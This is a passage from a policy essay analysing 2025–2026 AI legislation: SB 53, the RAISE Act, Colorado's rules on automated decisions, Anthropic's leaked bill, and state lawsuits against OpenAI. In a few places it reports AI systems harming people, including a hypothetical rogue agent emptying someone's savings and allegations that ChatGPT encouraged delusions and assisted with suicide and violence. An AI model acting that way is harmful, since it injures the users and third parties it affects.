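The SAFE AI Act would do the most for people who are harmed, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. None of the three joint papers recommended going that far. A company in Hugging Face's position could use this rule, and so might someone whose savings a rogue agent had emptied. It is less clear that a job applicant could, because a biased ranking is usually a fault in an action the employer intended. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

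Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above thresholds like California's. Officials would have to persuade a federal court of that risk. Labs could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. State civil-rights and child-safety laws would stay in force, so the people they protect would neither lose nor gain anything under the draft.

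The angriest objections came from safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators would need no licence, and that a court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer. Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Heck had asked in September for a law that lets the government block unsafe models. The leaked draft technically provides one, but the people who most wanted such a law worry that its procedure is too slow.

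A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A pause might save jobs that more capable models would otherwise take over, but it would not by itself compensate people who have already lost jobs to AI or been wrongly assessed by it.

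### Suing under the laws that already exist

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

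These suits are close to what Gebru asks for, since the attorneys general could accuse a company of misleading its customers without a new statute on superintelligence. The attorneys general can seek penalties and court orders that change the product, which a single family would struggle to obtain. Families who want damages for a death must bring their own cases, and OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits.

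The courts have not yet decided whether the accusations are true. The suits also came after the injuries they describe, so they show the limits of liability as well as its use. They cover harms that the new laws mostly miss. If a chatbot encourages one teenager to commit suicide, the harm is far below California's catastrophic threshold, and the chatbot has not made a "consequential decision" of the kind that Colorado regulates.

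### The extreme-risk coalition

If people worried about catastrophe had captured the legislative agenda, we would expect the laws they support to be strong, and laws on present harms to weaken where these people are most active.

Groups focused on extreme risk have influenced what the frontier laws contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), names the Secure AI Project as one of the bill's three sponsors and lists the Future of Life Institute as a supporter. Supporters also included the state's main union federation, the service workers' union and several child-safety groups, so the coalition was broader than the critics' account suggests.

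But the coalition keeps failing to win the substantive rules it wants. Its first Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and allowed much larger penalties. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it ignored whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments" or makes critical decisions. This objection resembles those of ethics researchers. Yet concern about AI in sensitive settings did not lead him to sign a union-backed bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, which he vetoed two weeks after signing SB 53.

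The states don't show a clear trade-off between frontier laws and laws on present harms either. California has the best-known frontier law and many laws on present harms. Hashim names three states for their frontier laws (California, New York and Illinois), and Colorado, the state that cut back its protection against discrimination, is not among them.

### Industry resistance

If companies were resisting costly rules of every kind, the pattern would be different, and both agendas would lose large penalties, outside checks and early deadlines.

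| | Stronger version | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| California, frontier models | SB 1047: outside audits; penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% | SB 53: no compulsory audits; at most $1 million per violation |
| New York, frontier models | Penalties of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Colorado, discrimination | Duty of care and impact assessments | Notices, corrections and human review |
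| European Union, high-risk systems | Duties from August 2026 | Most duties from December 2027 |

The California committee lists 13 ways legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns" after the committee first approved the bill. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul sought to scale back the RAISE Act after lobbying by technology companies. Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

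Business groups asked for the same concessions on both agendas. In California, three of them wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation of SB 53 before any penalty. They did not get it, but Colorado gave companies 60 days under its law on automated decisions. The US Chamber of Commerce is still pressing Colorado for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it asks for a year's delay after the final rules appear or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. EPIC and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

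Anthropic, however, supported SB 53, writing that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other labs already followed. This may explain why frontier laws survived in a weak form while Colorado's duty of care did not survive. A frontier law affects a handful of companies and requires little change from those that already publish safety frameworks. A law on automated decisions affects every bank, landlord and employer that uses the software, so it has many more opponents.

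Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the Colorado law more favorably, as the result of several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and people worried about costs. Legislators may have concluded that the 2024 version was unworkable, and a sincere belief that a law is badly drafted can produce the same amendment as resistance from industry.

### Party politics

Partisanship explains a good deal about federal AI policy. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and his Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's original law. xAI argued that the law's rules on algorithmic discrimination violated free speech and equal protection. In July 2026, the administration still singled out that law in a proposal against state AI rules, although Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

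The administration also opposed measures aimed at extreme risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state rules on frontier models. But *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in officials' statements and actions to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Bullock works at a legal institute concerned with AI risk, but the timing is plausible, and it suggests that a demonstration of danger influenced officials more than years of open letters had.

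Party explains much less in the states. Democratic governors vetoed SB 1047, asked for a weaker RAISE Act and signed Colorado's replacement law. The Colorado law passed by 34 votes to 1 in the state senate and 57 to 6 in the house. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny from both Polis and the federal government. The lawsuit came in April and the replacement bill on 1 May, so the suit may have hurried legislators, but attempts to amend the law had begun a year earlier.

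Party politics better explains which present harms get lawmakers' attention. Republicans have attacked rules on algorithmic bias, while narrow bills to protect children online have found support in both parties, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* shows. Protecting children from chatbots therefore has broader political support than protecting job applicants from biased algorithms.

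### What the record can prove

Industry resistance has the best documentary support of the three explanations, because a committee analysis and a governor's memorandum record the objections and the changes that followed. These documents show that legislators responded to their opponents, but they do not prove the explanation, because legislators might have made some of the cuts anyway.

The evidence that a focus on extreme risk displaced present harms is weaker. The two strongest cases are the demotion of discrimination in the European code and the missing layoff provision in the FRONTIER Act, but there is no record in either case that anyone gave present harms less weight to make room for extreme risk. A researcher could look for such a record by comparing successive drafts with the submissions of companies, safety groups and civil-rights groups, then interviewing the drafters. The European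 code would be a good place to start, since its drafts are public and some of its drafters also wrote joint papers.
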